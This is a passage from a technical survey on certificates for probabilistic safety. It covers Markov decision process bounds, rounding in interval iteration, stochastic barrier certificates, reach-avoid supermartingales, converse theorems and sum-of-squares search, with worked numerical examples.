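From any state with a finite rank, the system can therefore move through states of lower and lower rank until it reaches the unsafe set. The checker requires a finite rank for every state with a positive lower bound. The idle machine's rank would have to satisfy $r\ge 1+r$, which is possible only if $r$ is infinite, so the checker rejects the bound.

In an MDP, a lower bound on the minimum failure probability must hold under all policies, so every action must have a possible step to a lower rank. For a lower bound on the maximum failure probability, only one action per state needs such a step, but that action must also support the reported value, meaning that $x_s\le\sum_t P(s,a,t)\,x_t$.

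The job with the extra action "wait" shows why. Suppose a program reports lower bounds of 1 for "working" and 0.4 for "degraded". The reversed inequality holds for "working", since waiting gives 1. But waiting leads only back to "working", so the rank of "working" must be infinite. Working fast can lead straight to "failed", but it gives only 0.052, so it does not support the value 1. If any action could justify a finite rank, working fast would do so, and the checker would accept the false bound.

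If the program reports 0.05 instead, working fast supports the value, both "working" and "degraded" have rank 1, and the checker accepts. Together with the earlier certificate, this shows that the worst-case probability of failure lies between 0.05 and 0.06. The supporting actions with falling ranks also form a policy whose probability of failure is at least the reported value, so the certificate already contains a witness.

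### Certificates from linear programming

*Farkas certificates* are an older kind of evidence. They are named after Farkas' lemma, by which, if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, a solution to a related system proves this. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) compare them with fixed point certificates in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*. For an upper bound on the worst case, the two are essentially the same, except that a Farkas certificate also requires the initial state's value to stay below a given limit.

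They differ for lower bounds. A Farkas certificate for the worst case contains a number $y(s,a)\ge 0$ for each state and action, which one can read as the expected number of times that some policy takes $a$ in $s$. For a lower bound of $\lambda$, the numbers must satisfy

$$\sum_a y(s,a)\ \le\ [s=s_0]+\sum_{s',a'}P(s',a',s)\,y(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s\notin U,$$

$$\sum_{s,a}y(s,a)\,P(s,a,U)\ \ge\ \lambda .$$

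The bracket is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others, and $P(s,a,U)$ is the probability of entering the unsafe set in one step. The first condition means the system cannot leave a state more often than it enters it. The second requires the expected visits to produce enough failures.

In the job example, the worst policy works fast once and pushes on 0.08 times on average. The job starts in "working" once and leaves it once, and it enters and leaves "degraded" 0.08 times. The failures add up to 1 · 0.02 + 0.08 · 0.4 = 0.052, so this certificate proves a lower bound equal to the exact value. It needs no ranking function, because waiting adds the same amount to the entries and exits of "working" and adds nothing to the failures.

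For minimum probabilities, Farkas certificates require that the system has no end components apart from its final states, so an analyst must first collapse any others and provide separate evidence that the collapse is correct. Fixed point certificates work for every finite MDP and need at most one ranking function. They also bound the probability from every state, whereas the original Farkas certificates bound it only from the initial state. Baier and colleagues modify Farkas certificates to cover every state too, using a pair of solutions $x$ and $y$ that bounds each probability to within a gap the checker can compute.

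### How rounding breaks a certificate

In exact arithmetic, interval iteration produces certificates as a by-product, because in every round the upper bounds satisfy $B(x)\le x$ and the lower bounds satisfy $x\le B(x)$. With floating-point numbers, these inequalities often fail.

Suppose a state fails with probability exactly 1/3. The nearest standard floating-point number is smaller than 1/3 by about 2 · 10⁻¹⁷, so it is not an upper bound, and an exact checker rejects it. The error has no practical importance, but a checker that accepted small violations would lose its guarantee. An exact check rejects the wrong answer 1/2 on the models $M_n$ from the previous section for every $n$, including those where solvers with a fixed tolerance accept it.

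Chatterjee and colleagues use two remedies, separately or together. *Safe rounding*, which Kohlen and colleagues also use, rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but it can make the iteration converge more slowly or stop making progress. *Smoothing* moves each value only part of the way:

$$B_\gamma(x)=\gamma\,x+(1-\gamma)\,B(x),\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

Subtracting $\gamma x$ from both sides shows that $B_\gamma(x)\le x$ holds exactly when $B(x)\le x$ does, so smoothing does not change what counts as a certificate. It slows convergence but leaves some slack for rounding errors. In the job example, ordinary iteration from above reaches 0.052 and 0.4 after three rounds. The operator then returns the same numbers, so any rounding error in the wrong direction breaks the inequality. In exact arithmetic, the smoothed values approach these limits without reaching them, so the inequality stays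 strict and can still hold despite small rounding errors.

### What certification costs

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle that all their certificates are sound. The textbook fact that reachability probabilities are the least fixed point of the Bellman operator was surprisingly hard to formalise, because they found no source with a fully formal proof that the operator is continuous. They extracted a checker from the Isabelle development. It runs as an ordinary program and computes with exact fractions.

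They then added certificates to Storm and tested the extended tool on 447 benchmark problems. Most came from a standard collection, and the rest were added to include models with non-trivial end components. Each problem involves computing reachability probabilities or expected rewards, such as the average cost until a system reaches its goal. Each run had 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory, and the lower and upper bounds had to be within a relative difference of one in a million in every state.

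Exact policy iteration produced only valid certificates, while ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid ones. The best variant of interval iteration combined safe rounding with light smoothing ($\gamma=0.05$). This variant and exact policy iteration each solved many problems that the other could not, and together they solved and certified 396 of the 447 problems (89%). Checking certificates during development also exposed bugs in the new code.

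Generating a certificate usually at most doubled the running time of exact policy iteration. Interval iteration typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long with a certificate as without one, partly because of the smoothing. Generation usually finished within a minute for models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually ran out of time for models with more than 10 million.

In principle, checking a result takes far less computation than finding it, because the checker goes through the transitions once, whereas value iteration may need exponentially many rounds. The measured gap is smaller. The verified checker took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for up to a million. But the full process, from exact policy iteration to verified checking, took roughly twice as long as plain policy iteration, and some previously solvable problems exceeded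 the time or memory limit. The checker spends much of its time reading files, so a more compact format would help, but the files would still have to list every state, because a certificate contains at least one number for each.

### Several requirements at once

Many systems must meet more than one requirement. A server might have to answer every request with probability above 0.9 and fail with probability below 0.01. Baier and colleagues certify such combinations, including those with properties that depend on the system's behaviour over an infinite run. Their certificates follow the usual steps of the calculation.

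The model checker first builds the product of the MDP with one automaton for each requirement. A certificate checker can verify this product state by state, but it then needs evidence about the end components. To show that a group of states forms an end component, the certificate picks a central state and gives every other state two numbers. These show that the state and the centre can reach each other without leaving the group. A ranking function shows that no end component is larger than reported. Farkas certificates then establish the probabilities of reaching the end components that satisfy the requirements.

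These certificates grow linearly with the size of the product but exponentially with the number of requirements. The exponential growth is probably unavoidable, because deciding whether some end component can satisfy all the requirements is NP-complete. If there were always a short proof that none can, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

For about 88% of the 167 models, certifying the end components added less than 25% to the time needed to find them. Some of the exceptions had more than 15 million states. Certifying a whole query often took at most twice as long as answering it, but a few cases were much slower. For a single reachability probability, fixed point certificates were faster to compute. Baier and colleagues check their certificates in exact arithmetic but do not report a formally verified checker.

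The same numbers can help explain a violation. The states with positive entries in a certificate for a lower bound form a *witnessing subsystem*, a part of the model whose probability of failure exceeds the limit even if everything outside it is ignored. If the limit for the job is 0.015, "working" and "failed" are enough, because working fast fails directly with probability 0.02. If the limit is 0.03, the subsystem must also include "degraded". Baier and colleagues search for the smallest witnessing subsystem, so that an engineer has less to inspect.

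### What still has to be trusted

A formally verified checker greatly reduces, but does not eliminate, the code that can cause a false result. Isabelle accepts a theorem only if a small kernel has derived it, so users have to trust that kernel. They also have to trust the code generator that turns the verified definitions into a program, the compiler, and the computer that runs the program. In the system of Chatterjee and colleagues, the code that reads and writes the files is also unverified. A parser that misreads a probability could make the checker approve a certificate for a different MDP.

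The translation from the modelling language to the MDP is unverified too. Suppose a bug drops the action "push on" from the job. The values 0.031 for "working" and 0.13 for "degraded" then pass the check, because working fast gives 0.0304 and repairing gives 0.1279. The checker correctly reports that the failure probability of this MDP is at most 0.031, but the system the modeller described has a worst case of 0.052. For properties written as formulas, the translation into automata is also unverified, since the certificates of Baier and colleagues start from the finished automata.

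Better software, such as a verified parser and a verified translator, could close these gaps, but it could not detect a mistake in the description itself.

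## How can a single function bound the failure probability of a continuous system?

A certificate for a finite model lists at least one number per state, which is impossible for a drone or a chemical reactor whose state varies continuously. A barrier certificate uses a formula instead. If a function $B$ of the state satisfies a few inequalities, then $B(x)$ is an upper bound on the failure probability from state $x$, and there is no need to compute which states the system can reach from $x$.

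In the simplest setting, time passes in steps, and the next state is $x'=f(x,w)$, where $x$ is the present state and $w$ is a random disturbance. The disturbances at different steps are independent, and each has a known distribution.

### Ville's inequality

In symbols, a sequence of random quantities $M_0, M_1, M_2,\dots$ is a supermartingale if its expected next value, given its history, always satisfies

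$$\mathbb{E}[M_{k+1}\mid M_0,\dots,M_k]\ \le\ M_k.$$

A casino gambler's money behaves like this, because every bet is either fair or favours the house. *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, applies to supermartingales that are never negative. It limits the chance of ever reaching a level $c>0$:

$$\Pr(M_k\ge c\ \text{ for some } k)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[M_0]}{c}.$$

A gambler who starts with €10 and cannot borrow therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding €100, whatever their strategy and however long they play.

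To prove the inequality, let $T$ be the first step at which the sequence reaches $c$, and freeze the sequence from then on, as if the gambler went home. The frozen sequence is still a supermartingale, since a constant does not grow, so its expected value after $n$ steps is at most $\mathbb{E}[M_0]$. The frozen value is at least $c$ if $T\le n$, and at least 0 otherwise. Hence

$$c\,\Pr(T\le n)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[M_{\min(n,T)}]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[M_0],$$

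and dividing by $c$ and letting $n$ grow gives the result.

The proof fails if the sequence can become negative. A gambler with unlimited credit who keeps betting €1 on a fair coin will reach €100 with probability 1, though possibly after running up enormous debts.

### The barrier theorem

Prajna used this inequality to bound failure probabilities. Suppose that a function $B$ satisfies three conditions:

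$$B(x)\ge 0 \ \text{ for all } x,\qquad B(x)\ge 1 \ \text{ for } x\in U,\qquad \mathbb{E}[B(f(x,w))]\le B(x)\ \text{ for } x\notin U.$$

Then the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set $U$ from $x$ is at most $B(x)$. If we freeze a run from $x$ when it enters $U$, the values of $B$ along the run form a non-negative supermartingale that starts at $B(x)$ and reaches 1 if the run enters $U$. Ville's inequality with $c=1$ then gives the bound. If the system can start anywhere in an initial set, the bound is the largest value of $B$ on that set. If the starting state has a known distribution, the bound is the average of $B$ over that distribution.

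On a finite model, these conditions are the fixed point rule for upper bounds. The values 0.06, 0.4, 1 and 0 that certified the job example are a barrier certificate for a four-state model. If the system has a choice of actions, the third condition must hold for every action, and the bound then holds for every policy.

The original theorem, which Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas published in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, is about continuous time. There the state follows a stochastic differential equation, $dx=f(x)\,dt+g(x)\,dW$. The function $f$ gives the drift, $W$ is Brownian motion (a continuous random walk), and $g$ sets the strength of the noise. The third condition becomes

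$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial x}f(x)+\frac12\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(g(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial x^2}\,g(x)\right)\le 0.$$

The left side is the expected rate of change of $B$. Its first term comes from the drift and its second from the noise. The second term is positive where $B$ curves upwards, because fluctuations in both directions then raise $B$ on average.

This version of the theorem applies only until the state leaves a bounded region. The bound doesn't cover a run that leaves the region and reaches the unsafe set later, so an analyst has to choose a large enough region or treat everything outside it as unsafe. The constant function $B=1$ always satisfies the conditions, so a certificate always exists, but it may prove only that the failure probability is at most 1.

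### Allowing some growth over a finite horizon

The third condition is often too strict. If a system rests at 0 and $B$ is lowest there, any disturbance raises $B$ on average. A weaker condition allows $B$ to grow by up to $\beta$ per step:

$$B(x)\le\alpha\ \text{ on the initial set},\qquad \mathbb{E}[B(f(x,w))]\le B(x)+\beta\ \text{ for } x\notin U.$$

With the other two conditions unchanged, the probability of reaching $U$ within $H$ steps is at most

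$$\alpha+\beta H.$$

The proof adds to $B$ an allowance for its expected growth over the remaining steps. Let $M_k=B(x_k)+\beta(H-k)$, and freeze the run again if it enters $U$. In each step, $B$ grows by at most $\beta$ on average while the allowance falls by exactly $\beta$, so $M_k$ is a supermartingale up to step $H$. It starts at or below $\alpha+\beta H$, is never negative, and is at least 1 if the run enters $U$ by step $H$. Ville's inequality then gives the bound.

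The same bound also follows without Ville's inequality. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, use induction on the number of remaining steps. Let $V_k(x)$ be the exact probability of failing within $k$ steps, and suppose that $V_{k-1}\le B+(k-1)\beta$ in every state. Then for a safe state $x$

$$V_k(x)=\mathbb{E}[V_{k-1}(x')]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[B(x')]+(k-1)\beta\ \le\ B(x)+k\beta.$$

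### How loose a valid bound can be

Consider a system with a single number as its state and the rule

$$x'=0.5\,x+w,$$

where $w$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. It could describe the error of a controller that halves its error in each step while new noise comes in. The system starts with $|x|\le 0.2$, it is safe while $|x|\le 1$, and the horizon is 10 steps.

The function $B(x)=x^2$ is at least 1 on the unsafe set. On the initial set it is at most $0.2^2=0.04$, so $\alpha=0.04$. Its expected next value is

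$$\mathbb{E}[(0.5x+w)^2]=0.25\,x^2+0.01,$$

which exceeds $x^2$ by at most 0.01, at $x=0$. So $\beta=0.01$, and the failure probability is at most $0.04+10\cdot 0.01=0.14$.

The function $B(x)=x^4$ gives a much better bound. Here $\alpha=0.2^4=0.0016$, and the expected next value is $0.0625x^4+0.015x^2+0.0003$. The largest growth is 0.00036, at $x^2=0.008$, so the bound is $0.0016+0.0036=0.0052$. An exponential function does far better still:

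| $B(x)$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Bound for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| $x^4$ | 0.0016 | 0.00036 | 0.0052 |
| $e^{30(x^2-1)}$ | 3.1 · 10⁻¹³ | 5.4 · 10⁻¹⁴ | 8.5 · 10⁻¹³ |

The true failure probability is below 10⁻¹⁵. At every step the state has a normal distribution, and the edge of the safe set is at least about 8.5 standard deviations from the mean of that distribution, so the chance that the state is outside the safe set at any one step is about 10⁻¹⁷ or less. All three bounds are valid, but the first is more than a hundred trillion times too high.

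The bound from $x^2$ is loose because it uses only the average of $x^2$ after each step, and very different systems can have the same average. Suppose a system at 0 stays there with probability 0.99 and jumps to 1 with probability 0.01. The expected value of $x^2$ after one step from 0 is also 0.01. If reaching 1 counts as failure, this system, starting at 0, fails within ten steps with probability 0.096, so the bound of 0.10 is nearly exact. A proof based on $x^2$ alone has to allow for such jumps. Higher powers and exponentials can give tighter bounds because they give more weight to large deviations, which normal noise almost never produces.

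The bound is also loose because one function has to serve for every step. Mazouz and colleagues use a separate function for each number of remaining steps. The function for $k$ remaining steps may fall below the expected value of the function for $k-1$ by at most an allowance $\beta_k$, and the bound is $\alpha$ plus the sum of the allowances. If the functions are the exact probabilities $V_k$, no allowance is needed and the bound is exact. In the example, however, letting the coefficients of a quadratic function vary from step to step lowers the bound only from 0.14 to 0.132, so nearly all of the looseness comes from the function's shape.

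Using a separate function for each time step helps more when the unsafe set moves, as it does for a robot among other vehicles. A single function can handle moving obstacles only if their positions are added to the state, which increases its dimension. Separate functions can each fit the obstacles' positions at one step.

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) shows that barrier functions and finite approximations of the state space both approximate the recursion that defines the exact probabilities $V_k$. Finite approximations can come arbitrarily close to the exact value, but they take more computation. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) finds that the usual barrier conditions can be unnecessarily conservative over unsafe states and proposes strictly less conservative ones. The exact value on the unsafe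 set is 1, while a polynomial such as $x^2$ keeps rising there.

### Unbounded noise and infinite horizons

An infinite-horizon bound needs $\beta=0$, and no useful function satisfies this for the example above. Normal noise is unbounded, so from every safe state the next disturbance has a chance of at least 1.5 · 10⁻²³ of pushing the system out. The probability of staying safe for $n$ steps is therefore at most $(1-1.5\cdot10^{-23})^n$, which tends to 0. The system eventually fails with probability 1, so every valid certificate must be at least 1 everywhere.

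The same argument applies whenever the safe set is bounded and normal noise acts on the state at every step. A finite horizon avoids the problem. The example system's probability of failing within a trillion steps is still below one in 10,000.

Bounded noise can change the answer. If $|w|$ never exceeded 0.5, then $|x'|\le 0.5+0.5=1$ for every safe $x$, and the system could never leave the safe set. The function that is 0 on the safe set and 1 outside would then prove a failure probability of 0 for all time. Whether an infinite-horizon guarantee exists can therefore depend on how the modeller describes extremely rare disturbances, and data can hardly settle which description is right.

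A widely used theorem about *control barrier functions* once seemed to guarantee permanent safety despite unbounded noise. A controller uses these functions while the system is running. Let $h$ be a function that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. At each moment, the controller must choose an input that keeps the expected rate of change of $h$ at or above $-h(x)$. Without noise this works, because $h$ shrinks no faster than $e^{-t}$ and never reaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extends the rule to stochastic differential equations, under the name "zero-control barrier function". It includes the theorem that if a system starts safe and follows the rule, it stays safe for ever with probability 1.

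*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that the theorem is false with a counterexample. The system is pure Brownian motion, the safe set is the non-negative numbers, and $h(x)=x$. The expected rate of change of $h$ is 0, which is never below $-x$ in the safe set, so the condition holds. Yet Brownian motion that starts at 0 is negative with probability 1/2 at any later time, and from any positive starting point it eventually crosses zero with probability 1.

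The error was in a proof by induction that divided time into stretches between successive crossings of a level and covered the stretches one by one. Once Brownian motion touches a level, it immediately crosses it infinitely often, so all these crossing times coincide. The stretches therefore have length zero, and the induction never gets past the first crossing. Five later papers listed by So and colleagues had relied on the guarantee.

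They also prove what does hold. *Reciprocal* control barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the boundary, do give safety with probability 1. Written in terms of $h$, a corrected condition is

$$\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{h}\ \ge\ -h^2\,a(h),$$

where $\mu$ is the drift of $h$, $\sigma$ is its noise strength, and $a$ is an increasing function with $a(0)=0$. If the noise doesn't fade near the boundary, the term $\sigma^2/h$ grows without limit there, and the inward push has to grow with it.

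Even an unlimited push away from the boundary doesn't always keep the system from reaching it. The analysis by So and colleagues considers a ratio $\mu/\sigma^2$ that grows like $h^{-p}$ near the boundary. For $p<1$, the system can still reach the boundary if the noise stays above some minimum strength, even though the push is unbounded for $p>0$. For $p>1$ it never does, and for $p=1$ the ratio has to be at least $1/(2h)$ to prevent it. No real motor can supply an unlimited force, so if a machine's model includes persistent Brownian noise at the boundary, we can't guarantee that the machine will never reach it. We can still bound the probability that it does so within a finite time.

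### Reaching a target before failing

A delivery drone has to reach its destination without hitting anything on the way. The *reach-avoid probability* is the probability that a system reaches a target set before leaving the safe set, and here an analyst wants a lower bound on it. This probability can be high even if the system is certain to leave the safe set eventually, because what happens after it reaches the target doesn't count.

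To show that a system will reach its goal safely, a certificate needs evidence of progress as well as a bound on failure, because a drone that hovers forever avoids crashing but never reaches its destination. Lower bounds for finite models also need evidence of progress. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to provide this evidence in a certificate.

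One way to bound the probability of reaching a target safely is to pair a barrier function with a *ranking function*, which is never negative and falls by at least some $\varepsilon>0$ per step, on average, until the system reaches the target. The barrier function bounds the probability of ever leaving the safe set, and the ranking function shows that runs that stay in that set must reach the target. This suits computer programs, which stop once they reach a final state. The method gives no useful bound for a system that is certain to leave the safe set after reaching the target.

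An *additive reach-avoid supermartingale* does both jobs with one function $V$. To prove a reach-avoid probability of at least $p$, it has to satisfy these conditions:

- $V$ is never negative, and it is at most 1 on the initial set.
- $V$ is at least $1/(1-p)$ outside the safe set.
- Wherever $V\le 1/(1-p)$ outside the target, its expected value falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in the next step.

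By Ville's inequality, the chance that $V$ reaches $1/(1-p)$ before the system reaches the target is at most $1-p$. The remaining runs reach the target because $V$ is never negative and so cannot keep falling on average forever.

Suppose the example system starts with $|x|\le0.5$ and the target is $|x|\le0.2$. The function $V(x)=4x^2$ is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 4 outside the safe set, which corresponds to $p=0.75$. Its expected value falls by $3x^2-0.04$ at each step, which is at least 0.08 outside the target. So the system reaches the target before leaving the safe set with probability at least 0.75, with no limit on the number of steps. The function $16x^4$ raises this bound to $15/16$, or about 0.94. Without a target, the best possible upper bound on the probability that the same system ever leaves the safe set is 1.

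A *multiplicative* reach-avoid supermartingale must shrink in expectation by a constant factor instead of a constant amount, $\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\le\gamma V(x)$ for some $\gamma<1$, and stay above some $\delta>0$ outside the target. In the example, $4x^2$ satisfies this with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=0.16$. With suitable constants, every function of one type is also of the other. Shrinking by a factor $\gamma$ from at least $\delta$ means falling by at least $(1-\gamma)\delta$. Conversely, falling by $\varepsilon$ from at most $1/(1-p)$ means shrinking by at least a fixed proportion.

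Both theorems assume that $V$ is defined on a set that the system can never leave. For many systems, the only such set is the entire space. If $V$ is defined only on a bounded region that the system can leave, the proof fails because the expected next value of $V$ is undefined. Cao and colleagues fix this by treating $V$ as at least $1/(1-p)$ at every state outside the region.

A different approach relaxes the Bellman equation. The exact reach-avoid probability is 1 on the target, 0 outside the safe set, and elsewhere equal to its own expected next value. The certificate is a bounded function $h$ that satisfies inequalities instead:

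$$h\le 1\ \text{ on the target},\qquad h\le 0\ \text{ outside the safe set},\qquad h(x)\le\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(x')]\ \text{ elsewhere},$$

with a discount factor $\gamma<1$. Then $h(x)$ is a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability from $x$. Applying the last inequality $n$ times shows that $h(x)$ is at most the probability of arriving within $n$ steps, plus a remainder no larger than $\gamma^n$ times the largest value of $h$. The remainder vanishes as $n$ grows. The discount also rules out credit for hovering, because a state that always returns to itself must satisfy $h\le\gamma h$, which forces $h\le0$.

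Setting $h=1-(1-p)V$ turns an additive supermartingale $V$ into such a function. In the example, this gives $h(x)=1-x^2$, which satisfies the conditions with $\gamma=0.99$ and again proves the bound of 0.75. In general, the converted function satisfies the last inequality where $h\ge0$, which is enough on a set that the system never leaves. The relaxed conditions in this form can therefore prove everything that the supermartingales can.

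It is also possible to replace the discount with a second bounded function $g$ and require

$$h(x)\le\mathbb{E}[h(x')]\quad\text{and}\quad h(x)\le\mathbb{E}[g(x')]-g(x).$$

Summing the second inequality along a run shows that the expected total of $h$ before arrival or exit is bounded, so a run cannot keep a positive value forever without arriving.

| Condition | Useful if the system is sure to leave the safe set eventually? | Needs a set the system never leaves? | Convex? |
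|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier and ranking function | No | No | Yes |
| Additive supermartingale | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multiplicative supermartingale | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relaxed Bellman equation with discount | Yes | No | Once $\gamma$ is fixed |
| Second function instead of a discount | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column matters for the search because standard optimisation software can handle convex conditions efficiently. A condition is convex if every weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. The supermartingale conditions are not convex because the region where $V$ has to decrease depends on $V$ itself.

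The choice of condition also affects what an analyst can prove in practice. In one example, Cao and colleagues tested a two-dimensional system that moves in small, noisy steps. They could not find a barrier and ranking function even for $p=0.15$ with polynomials of degree 8, nor for $p=0.50$ with degree 10 or $p=0.65$ with degree 16.

### When a certificate is certain to exist

A search for a certificate may fail because the system violates the requirement, because the conditions on the certificate are too strict, or because the search covered too few functions. A *converse theorem* rules out the second explanation by showing that a certificate exists whenever the requirement holds.

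Every true upper bound on the failure probability has a certificate that proves it. As on a finite model, the exact failure probability, as a function of the starting state, is such a certificate. This is little help in practice, because the function may be discontinuous and have no simple formula, and finding it is the original problem.

For reach-avoid probabilities, Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, relaxed the Bellman equation to obtain conditions that are both sufficient and necessary. The converse applies to a single starting state. If the reach-avoid probability from that state is strictly above $p$, some discount factor $\gamma<1$ and some bounded function $h$ prove it. A suitable function is

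$$h(x)=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}],$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps until arrival, and $\gamma^\tau$ counts as 0 if the system never arrives safely. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $h(x)$ rises towards the reach-avoid probability, so it exceeds $p$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. The theorem needs the strict margin because the discount keeps $h$ below the true probability.

Real systems rarely start from one exactly known state. Each initial state has its own sufficient discount factor, and across infinitely many states these factors could come arbitrarily close to 1, so that no single $\gamma<1$ works for all of them. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue and Ong, 2026) proves that a single $\gamma<1$ does work if the next state depends continuously on the present one, the safe and target sets are open, the initial set is closed and bounded, and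 the reach-avoid probability is strictly above $p$ from every initial state. The certificate in the proof can have jumps, which makes it hard to approximate with a polynomial or a neural network.

A month later, *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) proved that a continuous certificate exists, and even a polynomial one. The proof approximates the discontinuous function from below with continuous functions. The approximation is close except on a set of tiny volume, and the strict margin covers the error as long as the system rarely lands in that set.

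This argument requires stronger assumptions. All states that the system can reach in one step from the safe set must lie in a bounded region, which excludes normally distributed noise and therefore the system $x'=0.5x+w$. The noise must also spread out the next state enough that any set of small volume has a small probability of containing it. A system with noise in only one of its two coordinates violates this, because its next state always lies on a line, which has no area. Xue and Ong tested their conditions on such a system. Xue's version adds a very small disturbance to the other coordinate, so the stronger theorem applies.

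In Xue and Ong's simulations, the lowest reach-avoid probability among 10,000 starting states was 0.8445. They searched for polynomial certificates for thresholds of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83. Degree 8 was not enough for any of them. With a second function instead of a discount, a certificate of degree 10 proved 0.75 and one of degree 12 proved 0.80, but 0.83 required degree 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, no certificate up to degree 20 proved even 0.70. $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$ is far below the true probability because the system typically needs dozens of small steps to reach the target, and $0.9^{50}$ is about 0.005.

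Xue's newer condition proved a bound of 0.83 with a polynomial of degree 16 and a discount factor of 0.9999. In a second example, it proved a bound of 0.55 where simulation suggested 0.5815. The gaps are much smaller than in the worked example with $x^2$, but these results required polynomials of degree 16 and 18 for systems with only two dimensions. They also depend on a numerical solver, so they are subject to rounding errors unless someone checks the polynomials exactly.

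For polynomial systems, Xue also proves that a standard search method succeeds at some finite degree whenever the requirement holds with a strict margin, but the theorem doesn't give that degree. If the requirement is false, the search can continue to higher degrees indefinitely, so an analyst who has reached degree 20 without success still cannot tell whether the system is unsafe.

The most recent converse theorem, in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026), covers continuous time and a finite horizon. The exact probability of staying safe solves a partial differential equation, and the certificate satisfies inequalities in place of that equation. If the failure probability is strictly below the limit from every initial state, then a certificate that is polynomial in state and time exists. The theorem assumes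 that noise acts in every direction at every point of the safe set, and that this set is bounded with a smooth boundary. These assumptions exclude some common models. Box-shaped safe sets are excluded because they have corners. A vehicle whose random forces affect its position only through its speed is excluded because no noise acts in the position direction. For polynomial systems, the search method again succeeds at some finite degree, but the theorem gives no way to know that degree in advance.

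## How are barrier certificates found, and in how many dimensions?

Finding a barrier certificate means choosing a function and proving that it satisfies the conditions at every one of infinitely many states. If the function is a polynomial, solving a single optimisation problem can do both. A neural network can represent more complicated shapes, but its conditions need a separate proof after training, which is usually the harder step. In the experiments on random systems described below, neither kind of certificate was found for a system with more than four dimensions.

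### Sum-of-squares programming

A polynomial cannot be negative anywhere if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials. Take the system $x'=0.5x+w$ from the previous section, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and $B(x)=x^4$. The condition on growth requires

$$B(x)+\beta-\mathbb{E}[B(x')]\;=\;0.9375\,x^4-0.015\,x^2+\beta-0.0003\;\ge\;0.$$

With $\beta=0.00036$, the middle expression equals $0.9375\,(x^2-0.008)^2$. This identity proves the condition for every $x$ without testing a single state.

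Other conditions apply only to part of the state space. To prove that a polynomial $p$ is non-negative wherever $g(x)\ge0$, it is enough to find a sum of squares $l(x)$, called a *multiplier*, such that $p-l\,g$ is also a sum of squares. Then $p\ge l\,g$ everywhere, and $l\,g\ge0$ wherever $g\ge0$. In the example, $B$ must be at least 1 on the unsafe set, where $x^2-1\ge0$. The multiplier $x^2+1$ proves this, because $x^4-1-(x^2+1)(x^2-1)=0$.

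To automate the search, we fix a *template*, which is a polynomial of a chosen even degree with unknown coefficients. Let $z(x)$ be the list of all products of variables up to degree $k$. A polynomial $p$ of degree $2k$ is a sum of squares exactly when

$$p(x)=z(x)^{\top}Q\,z(x)$$

for some symmetric matrix $Q$ that is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that $v^{\top}Qv\ge0$ for every vector $v$. In the example, $z=(1,x,x^2)$ and

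$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.00006&0&-0.0075\\0&0&0\\-0.0075&0&0.9375\end{pmatrix}.$$

Comparing coefficients on both sides gives linear equations in the entries of $Q$ and the coefficients of $B$. Minimising $\alpha+\beta H$ subject to these equations, with every matrix positive semidefinite, is a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem that standard software can solve if the matrices are not too large.

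The method needs polynomial dynamics, sets described by polynomial inequalities, and noise with known moments. It can also miss valid certificates of the chosen degree, since some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. The best-known such polynomial is $x^4y^2+x^2y^4-3x^2y^2+1$.

With $n$ variables, the matrix $Q$ has $\binom{n+k}{k}$ rows:

| Variables | Degree of the polynomial | Rows of $Q$ |
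|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 |
| 20 | 4 | 231 |
| 20 | 8 | 10,626 |

The largest of these matrices has about 56 million independent entries, and the program needs a matrix for each condition and each multiplier. The growth with dimension is manageable at a fixed low degree, but some of the two-dimensional systems in the previous section needed degree 16. At that degree, the matrix has 45 rows in two dimensions and 12,870 in eight.

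### How far polynomial certificates get

Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei (2024), in *PRoTECT*, present a tool that runs this search for several degrees in parallel. For random systems it tries degrees 2, 4 and 6 and keeps the best result:

| System | Dimensions | Noise | Horizon | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | uniform, within ±0.02 | 5 steps | 0.12 | 14 s |
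| Damped nonlinear spring | 2 | Brownian motion | 5 time units | 0.28 | 2 s |
| Two fluid tanks | 2 | normal, standard deviation 0.01 | 5 steps | 0.01 | 5 s |
| Temperatures in three rooms | 3 | normal, standard deviation 0.01 | 3 steps | 0.01 | 1,501 s |
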